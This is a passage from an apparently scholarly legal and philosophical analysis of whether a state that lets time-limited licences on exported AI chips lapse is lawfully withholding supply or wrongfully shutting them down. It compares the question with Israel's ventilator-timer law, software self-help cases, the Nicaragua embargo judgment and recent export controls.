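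Such tests can also mislead. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012), a survey by the philosopher Fiona Woollard, describes a simpler version from Shelly Kagan, under which an agent does harm only if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. Without the supplier state, the user state might have had no chips at all, so under Kagan's version even the off-command would not count as doing harm.

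Woollard more broadly criticises these tests for assuming that the agent's behaviour must make the difference to whether the harm happens. She cites Frances Howard-Snyder's example of an assassin who shoots a victim while a second waits to shoot if the first hesitates. The first assassin has plainly killed the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, an agency that cancels licences on day 10 cannot defend itself by saying that it would have let them lapse on day 30.

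### When someone withdraws help

Philosophers have long discussed situations where someone starts helping a person and then stops, and these are closer to non-renewal than either court case. Most of their examples involve deaths, and their main question is whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

Some philosophers doubt that doing harm is worse than allowing it. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who comes to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Smith no worse than Jones. McMahan also doubts that how someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome. Warren Quinn answers that the distinction concerns justification. It takes a stronger reason to override someone's right against being harmed than their right to be helped, but an unjustified failure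 to help can be just as bad as an unjustified harm.

International law resembles Quinn's position. A duty to help another state is harder to establish than a duty not to attack it, but the judges in the Tehran case treated the breach of a duty to act as serious. The useful part of this literature for premise 1 is its tests for distinguishing doing from allowing. No court has to follow these tests, but they address situations that a simple distinction between acts and omissions leaves unclear.

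Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have ended, and allows harm by withholding help or removing an obstacle that was holding the sequence back. Removing an obstacle takes action, but Foot still counts it as allowing harm.

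An example from Quinn illustrates the supplier state's case in its strongest form. A man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he hurries off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He has allowed the death, even though the neighbour was in no obvious danger while the man kept refuelling the furnace. Woollard explains this by saying that the sequence leading to the death is "appropriately independent" of the man's behaviour, and she accepts that the phrase needs further explanation.

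The furnace would have needed fuel whoever looked after it, but the chips need licences only because the supplier state required a timer. The time-bomb objection therefore also applies to Foot's account. The supplier state can answer that the harm is a lack of computing power, which the user state would have suffered anyway without the chips. But this answer proves too much, because if working chips are just an obstacle to that harm, an off-command also merely removes an obstacle, and Foot's account would class it as allowing.

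In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, Jeff McMahan (1993) argues that whether removing help does harm or only allows it depends partly on who supplied the help. In one example, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the person's enemy takes the net away, the enemy does harm, but if the firefighter moves it in the same way to save two other people, the firefighter only allows harm. It also matters whether the help was finished. Withdrawing help is killing if it was already working, complete and self-sustaining, but letting die if it still needed further contributions from the person providing it.

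If a third state jammed the network so that the agency's licences could not get through, the same countdown would stop the chips, but the third state would resemble the enemy who takes the net. The agency is more like the firefighter, but only partly, because private companies made and sold the chips and the agency supplied only permission to run them. It would resemble the firefighter even less if a factory in another country had made the chips and the agency had merely insisted on holding the key.

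Woollard later developed her own account in a book that builds on Foot and Bennett, according to the review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. Broadly, it matters in her account whether a barrier against harm belongs to the victim or to the person who removes it. The table applies her idea and McMahan's to the five cases, assuming that the companies own their chips.

| Case | What the agency does when the chips stop | McMahan: did the chips need more help from the supplier? | Woollard: who had a claim to what was lost? |
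|---|---|---|---|
| Silent expiry | Nothing | Yes, so it allows the halt | The agency, which had not issued the next licence, so it allows the halt |
| Refusal of a renewal request | Answers the request | Yes, so it allows the halt | The agency, so it allows the halt |
| Early revocation | Cancels the licence, or withholds the next daily one | Not for a 30-day licence, so cancelling it stops the chips; yes for daily licences | The user, who had been promised 30 days, so the agency stops the chips |
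| Off-command | Sends the command | No, so it stops the chips | The user, so the agency stops the chips |
| Undisclosed timer | Nothing | Yes, on a literal reading, because someone had to reset the timer | The user, who had bought chips without a known limit, so the supplier stops them |

Woollard's approach groups the cases more convincingly than a test that looks only at the agency's conduct on the last day. It treats an expired licence and a refused renewal as help that the supplier withheld, and the undisclosed timer, the off-command and early revocation as interference with something the user already had. A last-day test would instead group silent expiry with the undisclosed timer, and a refusal with an off-command. Woollard's approach also treats early revocation the same way however the engineers carry it out. Under McMahan's test, an agency could avoid the charge of stopping the chips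 by promising 30 days but issuing the licences one day at a time.

The undisclosed timer exposes the same weakness, because a supplier can ensure that the user always needs "further contributions" by making the product depend on its maker. Fuel is a real contribution to a furnace because it provides the heat, but a licence file adds no computing power, and the chip needs it only because of the timer.

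Woollard's approach creates a problem for the supplier state. If a lapse is an omission only because the user had no claim to further use, premise 1 begins to depend on the same facts as premise 3, which denies any duty to renew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns that building moral judgments into the distinction can make arguments based on it circular. The premises overlap only partly, because the sale contract decides what the companies own, whereas a duty to renew would be one state's obligation to another. But the supplier state could not establish premise 1 from the engineering alone.

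### Chips sold and chips leased

If companies buy the chips outright, they own the hardware and supply its electricity, cooling and staff. Only the licence still ties the chips to the supplier state. The supplier state's position is then strongest if the contract stated the time limit clearly and the price reflected it. A company that paid for a chip's whole working life, after being assured that renewal was a formality, could argue that it had bought more than one month's use at a time.

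Under a lease, the supplier keeps ownership of the chips and lends them for a fixed period. If the licence and the lease end on the same day, letting the licence lapse is much like a landlord declining to extend a tenancy. Under Woollard's approach, this would clearly count as allowing if the lessor is also the licence authority. But if a private company leases out the chips and a government agency holds the key, the agency is withholding permission to use somebody else's property.

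Leasing does less to excuse an off-command. An owner has a better moral case than a stranger for switching off a machine, but the leased chips are still in the user state, and the Dutch letter on sovereignty does not limit a state's authority over equipment on its territory to equipment that local companies own.

A chip lease can also run much longer than the licences needed to use the chips. Suppose a company leases chips for three years, and the agency issues licences for 30 days at a time but stops in the fifth month. The last licence runs its full length, but the lease still has more than two and a half years left. In substance this is early revocation, even though the agency never cancelled a licence.

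## How medicine and software law treated the same choice

Lawmakers in two other fields have had to decide whether letting a machine stop differs from switching it off. In Israel, doctors may not disconnect a dying patient's ventilator, but they may leave it off after a timer has stopped it. In the United States, a model law let software expire on a date in the contract but restricted the vendor's power to shut it down in a dispute. These examples are not sources of international law, but they show how lawmakers have put the argument about omissions into practice.

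### Why Israel wanted timers on ventilators

*Timers on ventilators* (Ravitsky, 2005) reports that most Western courts and bioethicists see no important difference between withholding life-sustaining treatment and withdrawing it. Traditional Jewish law, or halakha, does distinguish them. It generally allows people to refrain from interfering with dying but forbids hastening it by direct intervention. Halakhic writers compare the dying person to a flickering candle that nobody may touch. On this view, intervening is wrong even when death at that moment would be an acceptable outcome.

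Ventilators pose a problem for this view because they run continuously. A patient may refuse to be connected, but doctors who hold the view can't disconnect the patient later. Ravitsky expected that some people would therefore remain on ventilators against their will, and that others would refuse ventilation for fear of being trapped on it and die sooner than they needed to.

In 2000 Israel's health minister set up a committee, which included Ravitsky, to find a rule that religious and secular Israelis could both accept. The committee replaced the distinction between withholding and withdrawing treatment with one between treatment given in sessions and continuous treatment. Dialysis is given in sessions, so a patient who declines the next session is only refusing to start something new. Ventilation is continuous, so ending it counts as withdrawal. The committee proposed to divide ventilation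 into sessions by attaching a timer to the ventilator.

Israel's parliament adopted the idea in *The Dying Patient Law, 2005*. Under section 21, doctors may not withdraw continuous treatment if this is liable to cause death, even when a competent patient asks them to, but they may decline to renew cyclical treatment. The law also counts treatment as cyclical if it is continuous by nature but was "planned in advance, using appropriate technological means" to be given in cycles. Doctors may also leave a ventilator off if it stopped by accident. *Making Decisions About Artificial Ventilation at the End of Life* (Gilbar and Karako-Eyal, 2017) gives the example of a power cut.

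The timer would have worked much like a compute licence. In *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested*, Siegel-Itzkovich describes a 24-hour cycle with a red light or alarm after 12 hours. The patient or a representative could ask for an extension at any time. If the patient was determined not to go on, the ventilator would switch off at the end of the cycle without anyone touching it. Orthodox Jews had long used similar timers for electrical appliances on the Sabbath, when their law forbids them to turn appliances on or off.

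### The argument over trickery

Ravitsky argues that halakha sometimes forbids the procedure rather than the outcome, as a court may refuse to convict a guilty defendant on tainted evidence. In those cases, a different procedure, such as using a timer, removes the only obstacle. This is a reply to the objection that the timer only disguises a forbidden act, because if disconnecting a patient is wrong, setting a machine to do it later seems no better.

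That answer depends on the outcome being acceptable for other reasons, above all that the patient wants it. A supplier state cannot give that reason for letting the 100,000 chips stop, because the user state wants them to keep running. Israel's parliament also wrote into law that timed cycles count as cycles. International law has no such provision for chips, so a judge could ask whether the 30-day periods were just a way to arrange a shutdown.

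In *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, Barilan (2015) makes the more general criticism that the line between active and passive depends on how engineers happened to build the machine. In some early artificial respiration, assistants pumped air into the patient's lungs by hand. Each squeeze was a separate decision, so an assistant who stopped was just not helping any further. Stopping treatment became an "action" only when a machine took over the pumping and someone had to disconnect it.

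Hospitals already had ventilators that worked in cycles. When staff move a patient between rooms, they use a ventilator driven by the pressure in an oxygen tank, and somebody has to change the tank. According to Barilan, the committee never discussed these machines, although its members included experienced clinicians.

The legal scholar Andrew McGee, whose work Gilbar and Karako-Eyal summarise, argues that switching off a ventilator is also an omission. He reasons that a doctor who ventilates a patient by hand and doesn't squeeze the bag again is withholding treatment, and that using a machine to squeeze it does not change the moral position. Miller, Truog and Brock reply that turning off the ventilator causes the death of a patient who depends on it, but they still think this is justified when the patient has validly refused treatment. The two sides disagree about how to classify switching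 off the ventilator, but neither needs a timer to justify it.

If McGee is right, an off-command might also count as merely withdrawing help, at least where the supplier keeps providing something the chips need. If Miller and his colleagues are right, classifying the act settles little without the consent of the person affected. Neither view helps a supplier state argue that a timer by itself makes a wrongful shutdown lawful.

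Barilan also objects for safety reasons. Manufacturers work hard to prevent a ventilator from stopping by accident, whereas a timer stops it unless someone intervenes. The device would help the few patients who want to end ventilation, at some risk to the many who don't. Expiring compute licences involve the same trade-off, since a broken network connection could stop chips that nobody meant to stop.

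One of Barilan's arguments does help the supplier. He thinks a ban on disconnecting ventilators can shorten lives, because some patients would accept ventilation only if they could end it later. Similarly, a rule that whoever starts issuing compute licences must continue indefinitely would give suppliers a reason to sell fewer chips. A user state might then be worse off than if licences could lapse.

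### What happened to the timers

Hospitals never adopted ventilator timers. Barilan traces the idea to 1978, before the law, when the manager of a religious Jewish hospital put it to the hospital's rabbi, who approved, but nothing came of it. Siegel-Itzkovich reports that eight years after parliament passed the law, the Health Ministry had just set aside 50,000 shekels for each of ten timers for government hospitals. Charles Sprung, the intensive care specialist who had volunteered to test them, said that technical problems had plagued them and that he could not predict when they would be ready. In early 2015 the ethics board of Hadassah Hospital in Jerusalem approved a pilot study. But *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) reports that nobody used timers on ventilators and that ventilation therefore still counts as continuous treatment.

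Patients and doctors found other ways around the ban. In 2014 a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, asked a Tel Aviv court to let his doctors disconnect him from his ventilator. He might have lived for years with treatment, so he did not meet the law's definition of a dying patient, someone with at most six months to live. The attorney general argued that the spirit of the law still applied and forbade switching off the ventilator, but that doctors could gradually lower the oxygen to the 21% found in ordinary air, which would not keep him alive. The court accepted this. Lowering the oxygen in stages seems no less an act than switching off the ventilator.

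Gilbar and Karako-Eyal interviewed 22 Israeli doctors, who generally said they did not switch ventilators off. Some described less formal methods. One would leave the settings unchanged as a patient got worse. Another sometimes left restless patients' hands untied, and might not reinsert a breathing tube that a patient had pulled out. A third would "wean" patients from the machine as if they could breathe alone, knowing they could not.

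These doctors were mostly trying to respect their patients' wishes, and 22 interviews cannot show how common the methods are. But the interviews do suggest that when a rule depends on the physical method of stopping, people look for a method that complies. A supplier state would have the same incentive if it could avoid liability by letting licences expire instead of sending an off-command.

The distinction still influences medical judgement, though. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the joint commission behind the *Israeli Position Paper* on triage was split about equally over disconnecting patients with a slim chance of survival, but it was willing to consider withholding further dialysis from ventilated patients with poor prospects. In a North American survey of 600 physicians, cited by Gilbar and Karako-Eyal, more than 40% considered withholding treatment more acceptable than withdrawing it.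 Governments might likewise resent having chips actively disabled more than having licences lapse, whatever the law said.

### Software that expires

Software vendors have both options, since they can write a program that stops on a set date or disable it by remote command. According to the law firm Reed Smith (1999), American law had not settled whether a publisher could shut down software electronically without liability. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws tried to settle the question with the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (UCITA), a model law it approved in 1999 for individual states to adopt. The law firm Wiggin and Dana describes *electronic self-help* as a major point of contention in the drafting. The term refers to a vendor enforcing its rights electronically, such as by disabling a customer's software, without going to court first.

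UCITA dealt with expiry and self-help in separate sections. Section 605 covered "automatic restraints", meaning code or devices intended to restrict use. Section 816 covered electronic self-help after a vendor cancelled a licence because the customer breached it.

| Why the software stops | UCITA as revised in 2000 | After the 2002 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The stated term or number of uses has run out | Allowed, with no further notice (section 605) | Still allowed |
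| The contract has ended for some other reason than breach | Allowed after reasonable notice (section 605) | Still allowed |
| The vendor has cancelled the licence for breach | Allowed only if the customer separately agreed to it and had 15 days' notice; never for mass-market software (section 816) | Prohibited |

This is close to the distinction the supplier state wants. If its 30-day compute licences were software licences under UCITA, the agency could let them expire even during a dispute, and section 605 would protect it from liability for the resulting loss. Cancelling them on day 10 would not count as expiry.

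But section 605 expressly gives no authority to use an automatic restraint as a remedy for breach. A vendor may therefore use countdown code to end access when the agreed term expires, but may not use the same code to punish a customer who broke the contract. Whether the restraint is acceptable depends on how much use the parties agreed on. The section also requires the contract to state the duration, but the vendor need not reveal that code in the program will enforce it.

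UCITA is weak evidence of a general consensus, because only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 6226* (2001) would have enacted it in Washington too, but it did not pass. UCITA's drafting history is still informative, because the drafters first regulated self-help, then banned it, and left ordinary expiry alone.

### Four disputes over disabled software

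American courts had decided several such disputes before UCITA existed, and the results do not follow the line between expiry and command.

In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* (1991), farm equipment dealers had stopped paying for leased computers and licensed software. The software company disabled the programs remotely, using what amounts to an off-command. A federal court in Minnesota held that the contracts gave the company the right to do this, and an appeals court agreed in 1992.

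In *Franks and Sons v. Information Solutions* (1988), a federal court in Oklahoma barred a vendor from using a "drop-dead" device it had built into the software without telling the customer. In *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991), a Missouri company withheld payment in a dispute over its computer system, and the vendor locked the company out. A jury awarded punitive damages on top of compensation, and the appeals court upheld the verdict, so the unpaid bill was evidently not enough to justify the lockout.

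*Werner, Zaroff v. Lewis* (1992) is the closest case to an undisclosed chip timer. A consultant wrote a billing program for a New York law firm and secretly included an instruction that halted it after a certain number of bills. The consultant did nothing on the day the program stopped, but the court still awarded the firm punitive damages.

The consultant did nothing at the moment of the halt, yet fared worse than the company that actively disabled the dealers' software. The better explanation is that the dealers had agreed to terms allowing a shutdown and then defaulted, while the law firm had never agreed to a program that would stop. Harm also mattered, since a business that cannot open its own records may have to pay whatever the vendor asks. Four cases under the laws of different states are a small sample, but they fit the idea from the philosophy of withdrawing aid that a supplier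 may withhold only what the user had no claim to.

### What applies to states

The software cases give some support to the supplier state's claim that a disclosed limit on a new chip is an ordinary commercial term. They help much less if the supplier hides a timer or ends a promised period early.

International judges may draw on principles that most national legal systems share, but one country's medical statute and a model law enacted by two American states do not establish such a principle. The comparison with contracts is also imperfect, because the dealers in Minnesota had signed the terms that the court enforced against them. In the running case, the companies accepted the licence terms but their government did not, and the two countries share no contract law to define a fair term or set how much notice a supplier must give.

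A software customer can also ask a judge for an order before the program stops, as Franks and Sons did. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The user state may therefore have no court to turn to during the 30 days, and the supplier state may have no court in which to prove that it acted lawfully. This helps explain why international law still permits countermeasures, which are a form of self-help, while UCITA's drafters eventually banned electronic self-help. But countermeasures and electronic self-help are both responses to a breach, and the user state has not committed one.

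The harm would also reach many more people. A software shutdown mainly affects the customer, and a ventilator timer mainly affects a patient who has asked for it, but stopping 100,000 chips would harm hospitals, banks and households that had never dealt with the licence authority. Even before the 2002 ban, section 816 of UCITA prohibited self-help if the vendor had reason to know it would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest affecting third parties. Section 605 had no equivalent exception for software that expired on its stated date. That may be tolerable for a billing program, but patients in a hospital that relies on the chips face the same danger from a lapse as from an off-command.

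## The freedom of states to stop supplying one another

According to premise 3 of the supplier state's argument, no state has to keep another state's chips running unless it has made a special commitment to do so. This premise applies a more general rule that states may stop trading with or helping one another when they choose. The International Court of Justice endorsed that rule in 1986, and governments often act on it. But the usual examples concern aid not yet paid or goods not yet shipped, whereas the 100,000 chips are already in the user state's data centres.

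### Unfriendly but lawful

The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures* lists embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid, and restrictions on diplomatic relations or other contacts as forms of retorsion. A state may take any of these steps even if the other state has not broken the law.

Whether a lapse is retorsion or a countermeasure determines how freely a state can use it. Before taking countermeasures, a state must demand that the other side comply with its obligations and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate and as far as possible reversible, and they must end once the other side complies. None of these conditions applies to retorsion. If a lapse is retorsion, the agency in the running case could let all 100,000 licences run out over a minor dispute, without warning, and never renew them.

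The commission mentions retorsion mainly to exclude it from its articles, which deal with breaches. It does not explain which embargoes are lawful, and its example of aid covers only voluntary programmes. The international lawyer Nigel White, in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, describes a grey area between countermeasures and the sanctions of international organisations, where regulation is rudimentary and arguably non-existent. He doubts that the 2017 embargo on Qatar meets the narrow definition of a countermeasure. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt demanded, among other things, that Qatar close the Al Jazeera media network and cut its ties with Turkey and Iran. White sees the episode as an example of states acting as judges in their own case.

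Governments also disagree about how far this freedom extends. Developing states have promoted UN General Assembly resolutions that treat economic pressure as unlawful intervention, and Western states have generally opposed them. Many states still use such pressure and maintain that it is lawful. Their practice makes it hard to show that customary international law forbids embargoes in general, but it does not show that every state accepts them.

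### Aid, sugar and the embargo on Nicaragua

In the leading case, *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (1986) ruled on American economic measures as well as American support for the contras, the armed rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

The United States began by cutting off aid. It had given Nicaragua more than $100 million between July 1979, when a new government took power there, and January 1981. Under a US statute, the president first had to certify that Nicaragua was not supporting violence or terrorism in other countries. He did so in September 1980, but on 1 April 1981 the US government decided it could no longer certify this and ended the aid. Nicaragua's finance minister put the loss at more than $36 million a year and said the decision also affected loans already agreed. Nicaragua also complained that the United States had opposed or blocked loans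 to it at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

In September 1983 President Reagan cut Nicaragua's quota for sugar exports to the United States by 90%. Nicaragua's finance minister estimated the cost at $15 million to $18 million, because sugar sold at preferential prices on the American market. On 1 May 1985 Reagan declared a total trade embargo, which also barred Nicaraguan ships from American ports and Nicaraguan aircraft from flying to or from the United States.

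Nicaragua called these measures an "indirect" form of intervention. Its lawyers conceded that some of them were not unlawful in themselves, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation. The court rejected the claim in one sentence of paragraph 245, saying it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the customary rule against intervention.

By contrast, the court held that funding, training and arming the contras clearly breached that rule. The court quoted an official American report acknowledging that US policy had consistently sought changes in the Nicaraguan government's policy and behaviour. The judges therefore knew that Washington wanted political change, and they still did not treat the embargo as intervention. This helps the supplier state, which wants the user state to drop a law.

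But the court gave no reasons for its finding on the economic measures, and limited the finding to the measures that Nicaragua had complained of. None of those measures stopped equipment that Nicaraguans already owned from working. A later court could follow the judgment and still treat a measure that did so differently, depending on how it defined coercion.

Nicaragua had more success with an argument based on a treaty. In paragraph 276 the court stated the rule that premise 3 relies on, that a state need not continue particular trade relations "longer than it sees fit to do so" unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it. A 1956 treaty between the two countries guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation and gave each country's ships access to the other's ports. Either government could end it with a year's written notice. The United States gave notice on the day it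 declared the embargo, so it closed its ports to Nicaraguan ships when the treaty still required it to keep them open for another year.

The International Court of Justice held that the embargo breached the treaty's guarantee of free commerce and navigation, by twelve votes to three according to its summary. It also held that ending trade so abruptly defeated the treaty's object and purpose.

The United States could not rely on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary to protect" its essential security interests. The judges held that the American government could not decide alone what was necessary, because the clause did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". They also saw no evidence of how Nicaragua's policies had become a threat by May 1985, since Nicaragua had followed the same policies, and Washington had criticised them, for the previous four years.

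The other economic measures did not defeat the treaty's purpose. The cut in the sugar quota did not go far enough to do so, and the opposition to the loans was not closely enough connected with the treaty. Because aid was more unilateral and voluntary, ending it could violate the treaty only in exceptional circumstances. The court also observed that the American statute made continued aid depend on the president's assessment of Nicaragua's conduct, and that Nicaragua must have known this.

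The observation about aid is perhaps the supplier state's best comparison in the judgment. The state can argue that the 30-day limit was as plain to the buyers as the condition on aid was to Nicaragua, so the buyers could no more count on another licence than Nicaragua could on another payment. But Nicaragua received the aid as a gift, whereas the companies in the running case paid for their chips, which weakens the comparison.

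A general promise of friendship between the two states would not help the user state much either. Nicaragua argued that a treaty of friendship obliged the United States to avoid unfriendly acts. The court doubted that customary law contained such a broad rule, and read the treaty as protecting friendship only in the specific fields it covered. The user state would need a promise about trade in chips or about keeping them working, and the running case assumes it has neither.

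### The argument over Arab oil

Lawyers had debated whether states were free to stop supplying one another more than a decade before the judgment. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces, and Arab oil producers cut supplies to countries they regarded as supporting Israel or as doing too little to support the Arab side. In January 1974 the Saudi oil minister said that his country was not supplying "a drop of oil" to the United States, or to any refinery that supplied it. Europe officially faced a 15% cut in its oil imports from the Middle East until March. The League of Arab States told the American public that shipments would resume once the United States did what the League wanted.

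Paust and Blaustein (1974) argued in *The Arab Oil Weapon* that the embargo was unlawful. They interpreted the "force" prohibited by Article 2(4) of the UN Charter to include economic force, noting that the Charter's chapter on threats to peace regulates economic sanctions as well as military action. They also relied on the UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which condemns using economic measures to coerce another state, and considered it authoritative because states had adopted it unanimously. In their view, withholding resources from a state could violate Article 2(4) if it deprived that state's people of their own means of subsistence.

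Smith (1975), in *Re "The Arab Oil Weapon"*, accepted that the producers had attempted economic coercion but denied that they had broken any existing rule. He thought it strained to regard an oil boycott as force against a state's territory or political independence, and he was not sure what the declaration added to the Charter. Paust and Blaustein had judged the embargo together with the military attack and the Arab states' wider aims. Smith replied that a boycott had to be judged by itself, whether or not the attack was lawful. He expected the world to treat such boycotts as unlawful one day, but thought it did not yet do so.

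The drafting of the Charter supports Smith's view of force. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, delegates rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures to Article 2(4). White also thinks it is clear that states have understood "force" in the article to mean military force, and he cites Paust and Blaustein for the contrary view.

Shihata (1975), the embargo's best-known defender, instead presented it in *The Case for the Arab Oil Embargo* as a way to promote the rule of law when international organisations had failed to apply the relevant legal principles to the Middle East conflict. He argued elsewhere that Israel was illegally occupying Egyptian and Syrian territory, and that both countries had tried peaceful methods for more than six years. On that view, the embargo put pressure on states helping the wrongdoer.

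Shihata's critics attacked the claim about Israel's wrongdoing. *Arab Oil and the Middle East Conflict*, a letter to the *American Journal of International Law*, identified Shihata as legal adviser to the Kuwait Fund for Arab Economic Development and endorsed the American lawyer Eugene Rostow's argument that the attack of October 1973 was illegal. If Rostow was right, Shihata could not present the embargo as help for states lawfully recovering their land. Smith's defence did not depend on who was right about the war.

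A supplier state that lets compute licences lapse would have to rely on Smith's defence, because Shihata's requires an earlier wrong and the user state in the running case has committed none. The 1986 judgment is also closer to Smith's position, because the court rejected the American claim of self-defence but still found no breach of customary law in the economic measures.

Paust and Blaustein's narrower argument has lasted better. They cited US commercial agreements with Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Oman, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which Egypt had fully joined in 1970. The GATT lets a party take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. Paust and Blaustein read this as letting a party make only a provisional first judgment, since otherwise it could escape any obligation by invoking its own opinion. The 1986 judgment does not settle that point,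 because the treaty with Nicaragua lacked those words. But the court confirmed that an embargo allowed by customary law can still breach a trade treaty.

### Servers at home and chips abroad

The most direct government support for the supplier state is still the 2019 Dutch letter republished by CCDCOE. In the Dutch government's view, a state may cut off other states' access to servers on its territory unless a treaty guarantees that access. The government presents the measure as a response to undesirable conduct, but justifies it as a lawful use of the state's own sovereign powers.

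Those powers are territorial. When the Netherlands closes a Dutch server to foreign users, it exercises its authority at home. But the chips in the running case are under the user state's authority, so the supplier state cannot defend a shutdown by saying it was only regulating equipment on its own soil.

The supplier state can, however, argue that it acted only on its own territory. If each chip obtained its licences by contacting a server run by the agency, refusing to answer would be a refusal of access to a server in the supplier state, as in the Dutch example. Where officials deliver signed files without a live connection, they can say that they merely stopped signing files at home. On this reading, the example covers a lapse wherever the chips are, but not an off-command, which has to reach a machine abroad.

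The Dutch measure, however, takes away less than a refusal to issue licences would. A company that loses access to a foreign server loses the data and services on it, but its own computers still work and it can look for another provider. If the agency refuses to issue licences, the company's own chips stop, and no other provider has the key needed to issue new ones. The Dutch government did not address such a case. It might regard the refusal as a denial of access, or as an exercise of power abroad because the state controls foreign hardware through a server.

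The user state could also use its own authority, for example by ordering companies to remove the licence check. The running case assumes the mechanism resists tampering, so the order would achieve nothing. The user state would have full legal authority over the machines but could not restart them. Closing a Dutch server, by contrast, does not interfere with any other government's control of equipment on its own territory.

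### Spare parts, magnets and chip factories

Governments have often cut off, or threatened to cut off, supplies that foreign users needed to keep equipment running. These cases resemble the chip case more closely than those involving sugar or oil do.

Before its 1979 revolution, Iran received 79 F-14 fighter aircraft from the United States. President Carter stopped shipments of military spare parts that November, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran kept some of the jets flying for decades by stripping others for parts, buying parts on the black market and making its own. The cut-off is a clear example of a supplier ending support for goods that a foreign state had bought. It is weaker evidence that the supplier needed no legal justification, because Iran was breaching its duty to protect diplomats, and the United States could have defended the cut-off as a countermeasure.

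The F-35, an American fighter that many allied air forces fly, depends on American spare parts, software updates and files that help the aircraft recognise threats. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Politicians in several allied countries then asked whether the United States could also ground their F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft had a kill switch.

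That denial addressed a remote command, but many of the critics were worried about a gradual decline. Without American support, the jets would still fly at first, then become less capable as parts wore out and the threat data aged. The public debate was mostly about dependence and whether to buy other aircraft, much less about whether withdrawing support would be unlawful. This is consistent with premise 3, although allies that still want the support have good reason not to accuse the supplier of planning a breach.

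China has used export licences in a way that resembles short compute licences. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets containing them, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Some car factories abroad halted production while waiting for approvals. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing was limiting licences for American manufacturers to six months, which allowed it to reconsider supply twice a year. China announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them in November for one year under a truce with the United States. The April requirements remained in force at the end of 2025.

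When a rare-earth licence ends, China can refuse the next shipment, but magnets already installed in a car or a missile keep working. Buyers can store more magnets while the licence lasts. Treaty law limits even this freedom to refuse supply. In 2014 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against earlier Chinese duties and quotas on rare-earth exports because China had accepted trade rules that forbade them.

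The chip plants that the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix run in China are the closest parallel to the running case. Both companies had open-ended US authorisations to bring in chipmaking equipment containing US technology. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw these authorisations at the end of the year. It then gave both companies annual approvals for 2026, so their supply of equipment for 2027 depended on a further US decision. South Korea's government responded by negotiating with Washington.

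The change shows that a supplier state can replace standing permission with permission that expires, and that a close ally may respond by bargaining for the next approval. Bargaining does not prove that Seoul considered the change lawful, since a government may negotiate simply because its companies need the equipment. A practice becomes customary law only if states also follow it because they believe the law allows or requires it. The factories also differ from chips that stop when they have no licence, because without approval they could keep using installed machines until they needed parts or upgrades from abroad.

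### Goods already delivered and paid for

In all four examples the supplier controlled future supplies, and the buyer could keep using what it already had, at least for a while. That gave Iran time to find other parts, and it gives manufacturers time to use up their stocks of magnets. A compute licence removes most of that time, because the chips stop working within 30 days however well their owners maintain them.

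The supplier state can answer that this is a difference of degree. A jet also stops flying without spare parts, and few would argue that selling a jet obliges the seller to supply parts for ever. The buyer of a jet or a chip has the hardware but depends on the seller to keep it working. If a state may withhold a part that a jet will need next year, it is hard to see why it may not withhold a licence that a chip will need next month.

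Refusing to renew a licence differs from refusing to supply spare parts. Parts wear out whatever the supplier does, and an owner who is refused them still has an ageing machine that engineers may be able to keep running, perhaps with parts from another factory. A chip needs a licence only because the supplier built in a timer. Without a renewal, the owner cannot use a chip that is in perfect condition, and the design is meant to defeat any engineer who tries to restart it.

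A state that is free to withhold an export licence may still have to pay for the consequences. In 1988 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, set up in The Hague after the embassy crisis, held that Washington could refuse to license the export of Iranian-owned military items still in the United States but had to compensate Iran for the loss. The tribunal based this duty on the agreements that had ended the crisis, so it did not establish a general rule. A user state could likewise seek compensation without disputing the supplier's freedom to withhold a licence, provided that it found an obligation on which to base its claim.

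Premise 3 is therefore strongest for goods not yet supplied. If the agency refused to let 100,000 more chips leave the country, paragraph 276 would cover the refusal unless a treaty or another specific obligation required the sale. The F-14 cut-off is a precedent for ending support for chips already sold, although it might also have been justified as a countermeasure. To extend the rule to the lapse, the supplier state has to show that each new licence was a new supply. Otherwise the agency is ending the use of delivered goods, and the 1986 case did not involve a measure of that kind.

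These precedents do not support sending a command to disable chips. Carter stopped the supply of spare parts for Iran's F-14s but did not actively disable the aircraft, and the embargo on Nicaragua did not disable any American machines already there.

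## When a state is obliged to renew

Under the 1986 judgment, a state may stop trading unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it to continue. If the user state can show such an obligation, premise 3 fails, and the agency's silence at the end of the month becomes a breach, as Albania's silence about the mines was. The obligation might come from a supply agreement, an AI treaty, a treaty of friendship, trade law, or the supplier state's own assurances. A promise to the companies in a sale contract would not normally be enough.

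The running case excludes all of these sources, so each of them changes its facts.

### The promise to fuel Tarapur

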